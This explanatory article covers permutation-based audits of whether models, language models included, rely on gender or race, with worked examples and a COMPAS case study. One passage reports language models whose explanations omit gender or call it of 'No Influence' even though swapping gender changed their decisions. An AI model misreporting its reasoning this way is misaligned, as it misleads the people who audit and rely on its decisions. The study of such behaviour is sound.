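# Permutation-based measures of whether a language model relies on a protected attribute

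## What it means for a model to rely on an attribute

A reliance audit measures how much a predictive model's output depends on one piece of information about the people it assesses. Usually that information is a protected attribute, a characteristic such as gender or race on which a decision should not depend. One long-standing method is to shuffle the values of one input between cases and measure how much worse the model's predictions become, a quantity statisticians call permutation importance. They developed it for tables of data, so applying it to language models, which work on prose, takes some care, starting with how to define "rely".

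Suppose a company scores job applicants with a model whose input is a table with one row per applicant and columns for experience, qualifications, previous post and gender. To start testing whether the model uses gender, we can change the entry in the gender column, leave the rest of the row alone, and see whether the score changes. Now suppose the company switches to a language model that scores a written biography of each applicant. A biography has no single entry to change, because it may indicate gender through a first name, pronouns, writing style, and details such as a husband or a women's football team.

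### Group gaps, gender information and dependence

Saying that a hiring model "uses gender" can mean that its scores differ between men and women (a group gap), that gender information is present in its input or intermediate computations, or that its output depends on gender. Reliance means dependence: changing only the applicant's gender would change the score. Evidence of a group gap or of the presence of gender information does not establish reliance.

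A gap between groups can arise without any dependence on the protected attribute. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, simulated an employer who hired on years of work experience alone. The simulated women had 5 years on average and the men 11, so the employer hired men at a much higher rate. Yet a man and a woman with the same experience would get the same decision. Experience does give some information about gender here, since long experience suggests a man, but whenever scores differ by group, the inputs must differ by group too.

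A study of race gives the clearest example of a model that contains information about an attribute but shows neither a gap nor dependence. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except for a typically White or typically Black name. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names, and its decisions differed in only 22 pairs. However, the average difference between the two groups' activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) grew from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, which is still only about 1% of the size of the activations themselves.

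A model can depend on an attribute only if its input carries information about that attribute, but it can do so without producing different average outcomes between groups. For example, suppose half the men and half the women in an applicant pool speak a second language, and a model shortlists the men who do and the women who don't. It shortlists half of each group, yet changing the gender entry on any row reverses the decision. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar case, in which a bank chooses borrowers by zip code because zip code reveals race, then masks the pattern by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in taking one.

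A model can encode an attribute without using it, though researchers have often been tempted to treat encoding as evidence of use. They usually test for encoding with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found that models encode linguistic properties their task does not need, even properties that the researchers had distributed through the data as random noise. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, report a similar result for gender. They asked for workplace letters and emails signed with a man's or a woman's name. A probe predicted the gender of the name with an accuracy of 0.717, compared with 0.5 for guessing, but the name had no significant effect on how complex the replies were. This evidence is somewhat weaker because the probe ran on a small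 Llama model, while the paper's results on outputs come from GPT-4 unless it notes otherwise.

Some language models depend on gender in hiring tasks. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audits models using more than 24,000 paired job postings per model. Because the applications come in matched pairs, a difference between the two halves is evidence of dependence on gender and not merely a gap between groups. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, while models from 2024 onwards either favoured women or showed no difference.

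A model's explanation of its decision may omit an attribute that affected it, so an audit has to look at what happens when the input changes. In two hiring questions from *Walk the Talk?* (2025), a language model was more than twice as likely to choose the female candidate as the male one. Its explanations cited traits and skills in over 80% of cases and never mentioned gender. In *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026), models often changed their decision when the researchers swapped genders, yet labelled gender as having "No Influence".

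### Predictors, losses and distributions

A predictor f is a function that takes the inputs for one case and returns a prediction. A loss is a nonnegative number that grows as the prediction gets worse. With squared-error loss, a prediction of 5 for an employee whose later performance rating is 7 gives a loss of (7 − 5)² = 4. The expected loss is the average loss over the population. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, use these concepts to define how much a model relies on an input for its accuracy.

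Three kinds of distribution also matter. A pool of 100 applicants, 50 women and 50 men, illustrates how they differ. Ten of the women and 30 of the men have more than ten years' experience.

- The joint distribution gives the frequency of each combination of values: 10% of applicants are women with long experience.
- A marginal distribution gives the frequencies for one variable, ignoring the rest: 50% are women, and 40% have long experience.
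- A conditional distribution gives the frequencies within a subgroup: among applicants with long experience, 25% are women.

If an auditor shuffles the gender column, its marginal distribution remains 50 women and 50 men, but the joint distribution of gender and experience changes. On average, 20 of the 40 experienced applicants would carry the label "woman", up from 10 before the shuffle.

A gap is the difference between the mean score among women and the mean score among men. The women in the data also have shorter records, so the two groups differ in more than gender. Dependence is whether the score can change when someone changes the gender entry and leaves the record as it was. Datta and colleagues call an input influential if changing it alone can change the output. For gender, that means f(woman, x) ≠ f(man, x) for at least one set of other inputs x. *What is Proxy Discrimination?*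 (2022) makes the same distinction in terms of causal inference, noting that selecting cases by the value of one input generally gives a different answer from setting that input by hand, and that the two are sure to agree only when the auditor fixes every input. The paper also notes that a model may ignore all its inputs and return a constant, so a list of inputs doesn't show whether the model uses them.

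An auditor can check for influence with only black-box access, which means submitting inputs and observing outputs without seeing the code or activations.

### How a language model becomes a predictor

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt (the text that a person or program submits), it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Turning these probabilities into a score for a job applicant takes a further step.

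Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, explain the conversion using US census records. Their prompt first specifies the population by stating that the data describe a respondent to a 2018 survey of US residents. It then describes the person in short sentences, one for each column of the record, giving, for example, the gender as male and the age as 50. It ends with a multiple-choice question, such as whether the person's income was below or above $50,000, with the answers labelled A and B. The software calculates the score from the probabilities that the model assigns to "A" and "B" as the next token.

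In the job applicant example, a biography replaces the list of facts, and the question is about an interview. The auditor keeps the wording around the biography the same for every applicant and uses a fixed method to turn the model's answer into a number. The language model is then a function from a text to a number, so the definitions above apply to it.

The prompt can also ask the model to state a probability as a number. Cruz and colleagues found that for instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, these stated numbers matched real frequencies much better than the multiple-choice probabilities did, but had slightly less predictive power. The two methods therefore give different predictors, which may not rely on gender equally. Where a provider hides the token probabilities, an auditor can submit the same prompt many times and count the answers. The prompt can also present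 two people and ask the model to choose between them. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) does this with simulated patients. Its score is the probability that the model picks a given patient, averaged over both orders of presentation.

The wording held fixed in a prompt can change whether a model relies on an attribute. Tripathy and Buckmann had a second language model search for instructions that would lower approvals for Black-sounding names without explicitly asking for bias. One instruction it found was to prioritise applicants whose presentation, "including name and regional markers", suggested "social credibility". With this instruction, Gemma's approval rates were 37.6% for White-sounding names and 10.0% for Black-sounding names, although it had previously treated the two groups almost identically. A finding of no reliance therefore applies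 only to the model with the prompt tested.

### Attribute, proxy and concept

If a table has a gender column, a model can rely on gender directly. Without that column, it may rely on a proxy, an input that is statistically associated with the protected attribute and can stand in for it. Lipton and colleagues showed this in a hiring simulation. They trained a model using a method meant to even out hiring rates, which had access to gender only during training. The resulting model gave weight to hair length. It rejected some short-haired women whom a rule based on experience would have hired, and it helped some long-haired men.

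Work experience is also associated with gender in the same simulation, but it bears on the job, so it is unclear whether it should count as a proxy. Datta and colleagues offer a partial answer. They define proxy use as occurring when a quantity inside the model and the attribute strongly predict each other, and that quantity affects the output. By this definition, a bank that lends in a set of zip codes unrelated to race is not using a proxy for race, even though it could have inferred race from the zip codes it holds. They measure the degree of both association and influence, and leave it to human judgement whether a given use is acceptable, since a business need may excuse it. In most hiring cases, using experience would probably be judged acceptable, while using hair length would not.

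Free text adds the harder case of a concept, which is a property that a text conveys but that need not appear in any particular word. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation. After they deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mrs", new classifiers could still tell men from women with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy, on a test set where guessing would give 50%. Words like "husband" and "mother" helped, but too many words had some correlation with gender to delete them all.

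The same team also swapped the gendered words in the original biographies, which changed the predicted occupation for 4.6% to 12.2% of them, depending on the classifier. They note that this shows what the classifier would predict if the biography had used the other gender's pronouns, not what it would predict if the person had been of the other gender, since that person might have written a different biography.

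How much any one word signals a protected attribute varies with the kind of text. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five language models on Japanese résumés in a standard format and found that they favoured women. Removing the name removed nearly all of the effect. In Van Koevering and Field's letter-writing requests, the name had no effect, but phrasing that linguists associate with women (hedges, tag questions, "we" in place of "I") tended to produce plainer and less formal replies. Many men also hedge, so this phrasing is strictly a proxy for gender, but it is spread across the whole request. An auditor who switched only the names would therefore have missed the effect in the letters.

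### The choices an auditor has to make

An auditor first chooses which quantity to measure. One option is the rise in the model's loss when the attribute is switched between cases, which is the basis of model reliance. The other is the average change in the model's output, here called prediction change. Fisher and colleagues draw this distinction when they note that earlier work by Datta and others tracks changed predictions whether or not the loss is affected. If switching gender corrects as many decisions as it spoils, the loss stays the same even though many applicants get a different decision. Measuring loss also requires knowing the true outcomes, and a company rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed.

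The auditor then picks the unit to switch, which might be a column, a name, a bundle of fields or the whole text. When Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a proprietary score for predicting reoffending, they examined race, sex and possible proxies for them as a group, because reliance on any of these would be a concern.

The unit determines what is left to hold fixed, and the auditor must decide how strictly to do so. Changing only "she" to "he" leaves the husband and the women's football team in place, so the text may describe an unusual applicant. Changing those as well produces a counterfactual text, in which one concept differs and the rest stays as close as possible to the original, but someone must then judge what counts as the rest. Wu and Xiao could make this change exactly because they had simulated their patients. They replaced a patient's proxy values with the ones that patient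 would have had in the other group, and kept the clinical fields and the competing patient the same.

Finally, a measure of reliance needs a standard of comparison. The standard is usually zero for gender itself, but zero may be wrong for a proxy that carries real information. Wu and Xiao compared each language model with a regression fitted to the same eighty labelled examples. When the proxies did not predict a patient's risk, switching them moved the choices of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by 24 percentage points and the regression's by none. When the proxies were informative, the shifts were 21 points for the model and 23 for the regression. The model's figures alone look similar in the two settings, even though almost all of its reliance is unwarranted in the first and its reliance is about what the evidence supports in the second.

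## Measuring one model's reliance by permutation

Permutation importance began with random forests, models that classify a case by majority vote among many decision trees. Each tree learns from its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement, so some cases enter the sample several times and about 37% never enter it. The left-out cases are "out of bag" for that tree and can serve as its test data. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, used them to measure how much a forest's accuracy depends on each variable:

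1. After training a tree, shuffle the values of one variable among the tree's out-of-bag cases.
2. Run the altered cases through the tree and save the class it assigns to each.
3. Repeat this for every variable and every tree.
4. For each variable, give every case the class that wins most votes among the trees that did not train on it, and compare these classes with the true ones. This gives the forest's error rate with that variable shuffled.
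5. Report the percentage by which this error rate exceeds the out-of-bag error rate with all variables intact.

The shuffle attaches the variable's values to the wrong cases, so they no longer help predict the outcome. In one of Breiman's examples, a forest predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on the fourth issue tripled the error rate. A forest that used only that issue had an error of 4.3%, about the same as one that used all 16.

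The choice of loss affects the result. According to SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*, a software manual, Breiman and Cutler withdrew the error rate in 2003 because it was too volatile with many variables. They recommended the margin instead, the probability the model gives to the true class minus the highest probability it gives to any other. The margin changes even when a shift in probability is too small to change the predicted class and so leaves the error rate the same. An auditor of a language model must likewise choose whether to score its yes-or-no decisions or its probabilities.

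Out-of-bag cases exist only for models built from resampled data. For any other model, the auditor shuffles the input's values among the cases in a separate test set and runs the altered cases through the trained model.

### Model reliance

Fisher and colleagues turned this procedure into a quantity that is defined for any predictor. Write G for an applicant's gender, X for the rest of the record, Y for the true outcome and L for the loss. Then draw two applicants, a and b, independently from the population. Two expected losses follow:

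- e_orig = E[L(f(G_b, X_b), Y_b)], the ordinary expected loss, with b's record intact.
- e_switch = E[L(f(G_a, X_b), Y_b)], the expected loss when b's record carries a's gender.

Model reliance is the ratio MR = e_switch / e_orig. An MR of 1 means that switching gender leaves the loss unchanged, and an MR of 2 means that it doubles the loss. The difference, e_switch − e_orig, also measures reliance, in the units of the loss. G can stand for several columns, which then move together from one applicant to the other.

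In an example with four applicants, two have G = 1 and two have G = 0. Each has a score s based on the rest of the record, and the true outcome is y = s + 0.25G, so applicants with G = 1 do slightly better than s alone would predict. The model predicts f = s + 0.5G, which gives them twice the true bonus. The loss is squared error.

With the records intact, the model's predictions are 0.25 too high for the two applicants with G = 1 and exactly right for the other two, so e_orig = (0.0625 + 0.0625 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.03125.

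We calculate e_switch by giving each applicant the gender of each of the other three in turn, which makes 12 pairs. The score s appears in both the prediction and the outcome, so it cancels.

| Applicant's own G | G received | Prediction error | Squared error | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.0625 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

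The squared errors add up to 1.375 over the 12 pairs, so e_switch = 0.1146 and MR = 0.1146 / 0.03125 = 3.67. The difference form gives 0.0833.

### Estimating it from a sample

The calculation above uses the all-pairs estimator. For n applicants it is

e_switch ≈ 1/(n(n−1)) × Σ L(f(G_i, X_j), Y_j), summed over all i ≠ j.

The sum leaves out the pairs with i = j, which combine an applicant's record with that applicant's own gender. Nothing is switched in those pairs, so their loss is the ordinary loss, and including them would pull the estimate towards e_orig. They would make up a quarter of the terms in a sample of four, but only one in 1,000 in a sample of 1,000. A single random shuffle has the same problem, because on average one applicant gets their own value back. Pairs of different applicants who share a gender stay in, because e_switch is defined by an independent draw, which will often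 match.

For 1,000 applicants, the all-pairs sum has 999,000 terms. Fisher and colleagues also offer a split-half estimator, which needs only 1,000 terms but is noisier. It divides the sample in two and swaps genders between the halves, the first applicant in one half with the first in the other, and so on. The result depends on the order of the applicants. With the four applicants in the order 1, 1, 0, 0, everyone receives the other gender and MR is 5, but in the order 1, 0, 1, 0, everyone's gender stays the same and MR is 1. An auditor should therefore shuffle the file before splitting it, particularly if it is sorted by gender.

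When the attribute has only two values, the auditor can avoid this choice. Each record has only two versions, so the auditor can get both predictions for every applicant and weight them by how often each gender occurs among the other applicants. This gives exactly the all-pairs estimate with 2,000 predictions instead of 999,000, a large saving if each prediction requires a call to a language model.

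Fisher and colleagues also point out that these estimators are U-statistics, a well-studied class of averages over pairs or larger groups of observations. If the auditor fixes the model in advance, the estimates of e_orig and e_switch are right on average across repeated samples, approximately follow a normal distribution in large samples, and have known limits on their error in small ones. These results hold even though the pairs overlap. An auditor with 1,000 applicants can form 999,000 pairs but has only 1,000 independent observations, so a confidence interval that treated the pairs as independent would be far too narrow.

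An estimate that is right on average can still be wrong for a single small sample. If the population is half G = 1 and half G = 0, the model in the example has a true MR of 3, not 3.67. The sample overstates it because two of the three people each applicant can switch with have the other gender, compared with half in a large population. An auditor who uses random shuffles should repeat them and average the results, as Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) advise in *xplainfi*, a software package for such measures. This reduces the noise from the shuffling, but reducing the noise from the sample requires more applicants.

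### What raises and lowers the ratio

For a linear model with squared-error loss, Fisher and colleagues derive a formula for MR that shows what it responds to. Rearranged, it is

e_switch − e_orig = 2 × w × Cov(G, Y − r),

where w is the weight the model puts on gender and r is the rest of its prediction. The rise in loss therefore depends on the model, through w, and on the data, through how closely gender tracks whatever the other inputs leave unexplained. Changing the weight in the four-applicant example shows the effect on both forms of the measure.

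| Weight on gender | e_orig | e_switch | MR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03125 | 0.03125 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.24 | 0.00005 | 0.04005 | 801 | 0.0400 |
| 0.5 | 0.03125 | 0.1146 | 3.67 | 0.0833 |
| −0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0833 | 0.67 | −0.0417 |

The model with a weight of 0.24 uses gender less than half as heavily as the original model, yet its MR is more than 200 times as high. This is because it is almost perfectly accurate, so e_orig is close to zero, and dividing by it turns even a small added error into a large ratio. Fisher and colleagues prefer the ratio because it allows comparison between problems whose outcomes are on different scales, but they acknowledge that the difference is more stable when the ordinary loss is small. The difference also makes it easier to calculate a confidence interval. It makes sense to report both measures, along with e_orig.

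The models with weights of 0 and 0.5 are equally accurate, but one ignores gender and the other has an MR of 3.67. Accuracy therefore doesn't determine reliance, which is why it helps to look at model class reliance, the range of MR among models that predict about equally well.

In the last row MR is below 1. This model penalises applicants with G = 1 when it should favour them, so replacing their gender with someone else's improves its predictions on average. An MR below 1 is a sign that the model depends on gender but uses it in the wrong direction. Fisher and colleagues call such values harder to interpret and show that in many cases a model with an MR of exactly 1 would predict at least as well. Here that is the zero-weight model, whose loss is a quarter as large. With a small sample, an estimate slightly below 1 may also be noise around 1.

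### Prediction change and quantitative input influence

The formula also shows that MR can miss reliance altogether. If gender is unrelated to what the other inputs leave unexplained, the covariance is zero and MR is 1, no matter how much weight the model puts on gender.

Suppose a company uses a model that hires every man who applies and no women, and that half of the men and half of the women would do well in the job. The model predicts performance from gender alone, so it is wrong half the time. It is still wrong half the time after each applicant's gender is switched with a random person's, because the applicant's own gender was no better a predictor. Both losses are 0.5, so MR is 1, even though gender determines every decision.

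MR is working as intended here, since it measures how much of the model's accuracy comes from gender, and this model gets none from it. But a woman rejected because of her gender is harmed whether or not using gender made the model more accurate. An audit for discrimination therefore also needs prediction change, which an auditor can measure even for applicants the company rejected.

The main version of prediction change is quantitative input influence, or QII, which Datta, Sen and Zick (2016) introduced in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*. The auditor picks a quantity of interest Q, such as the share of women the model approves, and calculates it twice: once on the real data, and once with the input under study replaced by a random draw from its own marginal distribution. The influence of the input is the difference:

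QII = Q(real data) − Q(data with the input replaced).

The running example is a moving company whose hiring model receives both gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated. The model approves 20% of women. Replacing each woman's gender entry with a random one does not change that rate, but replacing her lifting ability raises it by 20%. The approval rate for women therefore depends on lifting ability, which the company may be able to defend as a business necessity, and shows no dependence on gender.

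The share of women approved can change little even when many individual decisions reverse, because the reversals can cancel out. Datta, Sen and Zick therefore also define an average QII, the probability that randomly replacing an input changes a person's classification. For the coin-toss model, with equal numbers of men and women, the average QII of gender is 0.5, because half of the random replacements leave the applicant's gender unchanged. If the auditor instead changed every man to a woman and every woman to a man, all the decisions would reverse. Both procedures show whether the model depends on gender, but they give different numbers, so a report of prediction change should state how the auditor chose the new values.

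Datta, Sen and Zick tested the average QII on classifiers that they had trained with and without gender as an input. For one pair, logistic regressions that predicted income from US census data, their measure of disparity between men and women was 0.286 with gender and 0.295 without it, so it did not show that only the first classifier used gender. The average QII of gender was 0.036 for the first and, necessarily, 0 for the second. The 0.036 is not as small as it looks. About two thirds of the people in the data were men, so even a classifier that decided by gender alone would have scored only about 0.44.

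The zero for the second classifier doesn't rule out that it used marital status or occupation as a proxy. The auditor has to replace those inputs to find out.

Replacing one input at a time can also miss influence. Suppose a model approves only people who are old and have a high income. Changing only the age or only the income of a young person with a low income makes no difference, but changing both gets the person approved. In the census data, no single input had any influence on the classification for more than half of the 19,537 people whom Datta, Sen and Zick evaluated. They therefore extend QII to sets of inputs that the auditor replaces together. They divide a set's influence among its members using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what each input adds over every order in which the auditor could replace the inputs.

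Estimating an average QII takes a moderate amount of computation. The average lies between 0 and 1, and ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) random replacements are enough to estimate it to within ε with probability 1 − δ, however large the dataset. For example, about 740 replacements are enough for an error of at most 0.05 with 95% probability.

### Dropping the variable and refitting

Another common test, called leave-one-covariate-out, is to remove the gender column, train a new model on the remaining data, and measure how much accuracy falls. Unlike the shuffle, this test compares two models, and neither may be the one under audit. Fisher and colleagues call the result "algorithm reliance" because both models come from the same training algorithm. Burk and colleagues make the same distinction between an input's importance to one fixed model and its importance to a learning method.

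The two tests differ most when the data contain a good proxy. Breiman found this in a dataset on diabetes. Shuffling variable 8 raised the forest's error more than shuffling any other variable except variable 2. But a forest that used variable 2 alone had an error of 29.7%, and adding variable 8 reduced it only to 29.4%. Variable 8 carried some of the same information as variable 2, so a forest given both variables used both, though it could have been almost as accurate without variable 8.

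*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) gives an example in which the gap between refitting without a variable and shuffling it can be calculated. The outcome is the product of two independent variables, Z and W, plus noise. The data also include a proxy for Z, whose correlation with Z is ρ. Removing Z and refitting raises the expected squared error by 1 − ρ², because the new model can use the proxy. At ρ = 0.9 the rise is only 0.19. The best model with access to all the variables ignores the proxy and uses Z itself, so shuffling Z raises that model's error by 2 at any value of ρ. An auditor who looked only at the refit at ρ = 0.9 would wrongly conclude that this model hardly relies on Z.

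*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) proves that, for models that are optimal under squared-error or cross-entropy loss, a nonzero result from the refit means that the variable carries information about the outcome that the other inputs lack. This helps a company decide whether it would lose accuracy if it stopped collecting gender, but it doesn't establish whether the company's current model treats a woman differently from a man with the same record.

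Outside auditors can rarely retrain a large language model. The closest they can get is when the prompt contains labelled examples for the model to learn from. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen study models for tabular data that learn in this way, and they "refit" by deleting the variable from both the examples and the new cases, without changing the model's weights.

### Following a fairness gap instead of the loss

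Two papers from 2026 keep the permutation but replace the loss with a measure of unfairness between groups. In a study of parole decisions, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, start from a score S such as the difference between two groups' true positive rates, the shares of actual positive cases that the model identifies. They shuffle one input K times, recalculate the score after each shuffle, and define the input's importance as

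S − (S₁ + … + S_K)/K.

If S is positive, a positive result means that shuffling the input narrows the gap, so the input was contributing to it. Daish and colleagues propose this calculation but don't apply it to a real model. The charts they showed their 48 participants came from a random-number generator.

Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, also measure unfairness before and after a shuffle, but they train a new model on the shuffled data. Their score therefore describes the training algorithm, as drop-and-refit does, despite having "permutation" in its name. They also subtract in the opposite order, so a negative score means that the input makes the model less fair. In a simulation with ten inputs, the two that were correlated with the protected attribute received strongly negative scores. A second version of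 their score removes the input instead of shuffling it. On census income data, with gender as the protected attribute, that version unsurprisingly gave its most negative score to the category "husband". *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) likewise removes an input, refits the model and recalculates a fairness score.

In 2016, Datta, Sen and Zick calculated the change in bias after permuting an input, without retraining the model. They used the difference in selection rates between two groups as the quantity of interest in QII. Little and colleagues state that neither Datta, Sen and Zick nor Fisher and colleagues calculated this change, but they are wrong about the 2016 work. In one of its income classifiers, marital status had more influence on the gap between men and women than gender did.

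The method is best used to find which input is responsible for a gap that the auditor has already seen. It is a poor test of whether the model depends on gender. For the model that shortlists men who speak a second language and women who don't, the gap in selection rates is zero both before and after shuffling gender, although every decision depends on gender.

The four measures also give different results for the coin-toss model. The table assumes equal numbers of men and women and uses the gap in selection rates as the fairness measure.

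| Measure | Question | Are true outcomes necessary? | Result for the coin-toss model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reliance | How much does this model's accuracy depend on gender? | Yes | MR = 1 |
| Average QII | How often does a random gender entry change this model's decision? | No | 0.5 |
| Drop and refit | How much accuracy does a newly trained model lose without gender? | Yes | No loss |
| Fairness gap under permutation | How much does gender contribute to this model's gap between groups? | Only for some gaps, such as true positive rates | Gap falls from 100 percentage points to 0 |

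## Bounding reliance across all models that predict well

Equally accurate models can differ in how much they rely on gender, as in the four-applicant example. One model's MR therefore doesn't show whether accurate prediction requires gender, or how heavily an accurate model could rely on it. The first question matters when a company argues that it can't predict accurately without gender. The second matters when the company may retrain its model, or when the auditor can't test the model. Fisher and colleagues address both by calculating the range of MR across all models that predict well.

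### Rashomon sets and model class reliance

The calculation starts with three choices: a class F of candidate models, such as all linear models with the same inputs; a reference model f_ref; and a margin ε. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected loss is at most ε above that of the reference model:

R(ε) = {f in F : e_orig(f) ≤ e_orig(f_ref) + ε}.

The name comes from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Model class reliance, or MCR, is the range from the lowest to the highest MR in this set:

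MCR− = min MR(f) and MCR+ = max MR(f), over all f in R(ε).

A version of the four-applicant example shows how this works. Suppose the population is large, half of it has G = 1, and the outcome is s + 0.25G plus random noise with a variance of 0.05. The class consists of every model of the form f = s + wG. For a model with weight w,

e_orig = 0.05 + (w − 0.25)²/2 and e_switch = e_orig + w/8.

The best weight is 0.25, which gives a loss of 0.05 and an MR of 1.625. If that model is the reference and the margin is 10% of its loss, the Rashomon set contains every model with a loss of at most 0.055. Their weights run from 0.15 to 0.35, and MR rises with the weight over that interval, so the MCR is [1.34, 1.80].

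When MCR− is well above 1, as it is here, every accurate model in the class relies on the variable, so no model of this form can stay within 10% of the best loss without using gender. When MCR+ is close to 1, no accurate model relies on the variable much, and the company could drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the range runs from 1 to a high value, some accurate models rely on gender heavily and others not at all. A company whose model relies on it heavily then can't use accuracy to justify that model. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) lists finding less discriminatory models as one of two notable reasons to search a Rashomon set.

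The range depends on the margin and on how predictable the outcome is. In the example, ignoring gender adds 0.03125 to the loss, so the Rashomon set includes the zero-weight model only if the margin is at least 62.5% of the reference loss. If the noise had a variance of 0.5, a 10% margin would be 0.05, which is enough to include that model. A lower end of 1 may therefore mean only that the outcome is hard to predict, so that ignoring useful information increases the loss by a small percentage.

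The effects of the other two choices, the reference model and the model class, are less predictable. Fisher and colleagues recommend fixing the reference model in advance or training it on separate data. A reference that is worse than the best model in the class makes the set larger, so the range is, if anything, too wide. Adding new types of model to the class while keeping the reference and margin fixed can widen the range but not narrow it.

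### Computing the range

A class such as the linear models has infinitely many members, so the auditor has to find the ends of the range by optimisation. Minimising the ratio e_switch / e_orig directly is difficult. Fisher and colleagues instead minimise weighted sums of the two losses. For the lower end:

1. Pick a weight γ and find h, the smallest value of γ × e_orig + e_switch for any model in the class.
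2. Every model then has e_switch ≥ h − γ × e_orig. Dividing by e_orig gives MR ≥ h/e_orig − γ.
3. Models in the Rashomon set have an e_orig no higher than the cutoff c, which is the reference loss plus ε. As long as h is not negative, all of them have MR ≥ h/c − γ.
4. Use a binary search to find the γ that gives the highest bound.

In the example, c is 0.055. Setting γ = 1 gives h = 0.1273 and a bound of 1.32, which is valid but slightly too low. Setting γ = 0.25 gives h = 0.0875 and a bound of 0.0875/0.055 − 0.25 = 1.34, the exact lower end.

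The upper end comes from minimising e_orig + γ × e_switch with a negative γ, which favours models that do well on the real records and badly on the switched ones.

The lower end is usually easier to compute than the upper end. With a positive γ, the weighted sum is an ordinary training loss on an enlarged dataset that contains the real records and all the switched ones, each with its own weight, so a method that can train the model can usually minimise it. The upper end involves subtracting a loss, and the result may have many local minima where an optimiser can get stuck.

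Linear models with squared-error loss avoid this problem. Both losses are quadratic functions of the model's coefficients, so any weighted sum of them is also quadratic, even when one weight is negative. Standard methods can find the global minimum of such a function, even with a limit on the size of the coefficients. This also holds for kernel models, which predict from a case's similarity to a set of reference cases. They can capture curves and interactions between inputs, but their predictions are still linear in the weights on those similarities. For other convex losses, such as that of logistic regression, Fisher and colleagues propose a search that always gives valid bounds, but the search may be slow and the bounds loose when the model has many parameters.

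These calculations give the range for one sample. Fisher and colleagues prove that this range is probably close to the population range when the sample is large and the class is not too complex, but their guaranteed intervals are too wide to use. They therefore use a bootstrap, which resamples the data many times with replacement and recalculates the range each time. The bootstrap interval runs from the 2.5th percentile of the lower ends to the 97.5th percentile of the upper ends.

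### Auditing COMPAS without access to it

The main application is to COMPAS, whose developer keeps the model secret. An outsider can't submit a defendant's record with the race changed, but a public dataset contains the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica found a linear model of these scores that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, object that another model might reproduce the scores equally well without using race. MCR can check this by bounding how much the models that predict the scores well rely on race.

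Fisher and colleagues analysed the 3,373 defendants recorded in the data as African-American or Caucasian. The models predicted the COMPAS violent recidivism score, not whether the person reoffended, so an accurate model is one that closely predicts that score. The models' inputs were race, sex, age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony. Fisher and colleagues used 500 defendants to set up a class of kernel models and train the reference model, and the other 2,873 to estimate reliance. The margin was 10% of the cross-validated loss, which is the average loss on cases held out during training.

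| Inputs switched together | MR of reference model | Loss ratio after dropping and refitting | MCR | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 0.94 | [1.00, 1.56] | [1.00, 1.73] |
| Age, priors and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.87 | [1.77, 3.61] | [1.62, 3.96] |

Some models in the class imitate COMPAS to within the margin without relying on race or sex. For the others, switching race and sex raises the loss by at most 56%. Neither the reference model's value of 1.09 nor the refit could have established that limit. Every model within the margin relies more on age, priors and charge than on race and sex, since the lowest reliance on age, priors and charge is 1.77 and the highest on race and sex is 1.56. The bootstrap intervals overlap slightly, so sampling error leaves some doubt about that ordering.

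Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play somewhere between no role and a modest role in the COMPAS score. They are more cautious about the 3.61 for age, priors and charge. It is the highest MR of any model in the class, accurate or not, and it is set by the limit on the models' weights, so COMPAS could rely on those inputs more.

### The assumption behind the COMPAS result

These figures describe the imitations. To apply them to COMPAS, Fisher and colleagues assume that the class contains at least one accurate imitation that relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on either those variables or proxies for them that are missing from the data. This is weaker than assuming that the class contains COMPAS itself, but the public data can't confirm it.

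MCR intervals could miss the true function's MR if the models in the class can't fit that function's shape. In a simulation, Fisher and colleagues generated outcomes from a curved function and then calculated MCR for linear models, aiming for intervals that contained the true function's MR in at least 95% of samples. The intervals met this target up to moderate curvature, where standard bootstrap intervals for a single linear model had already begun to fail, but they were typically two to four times as wide as the standard ones. With stronger curvature both methods failed, and larger samples generally made the errors worse because the intervals narrowed around the wrong values. The kernel class in the COMPAS analysis can fit curves, so this is probably not its main weakness.

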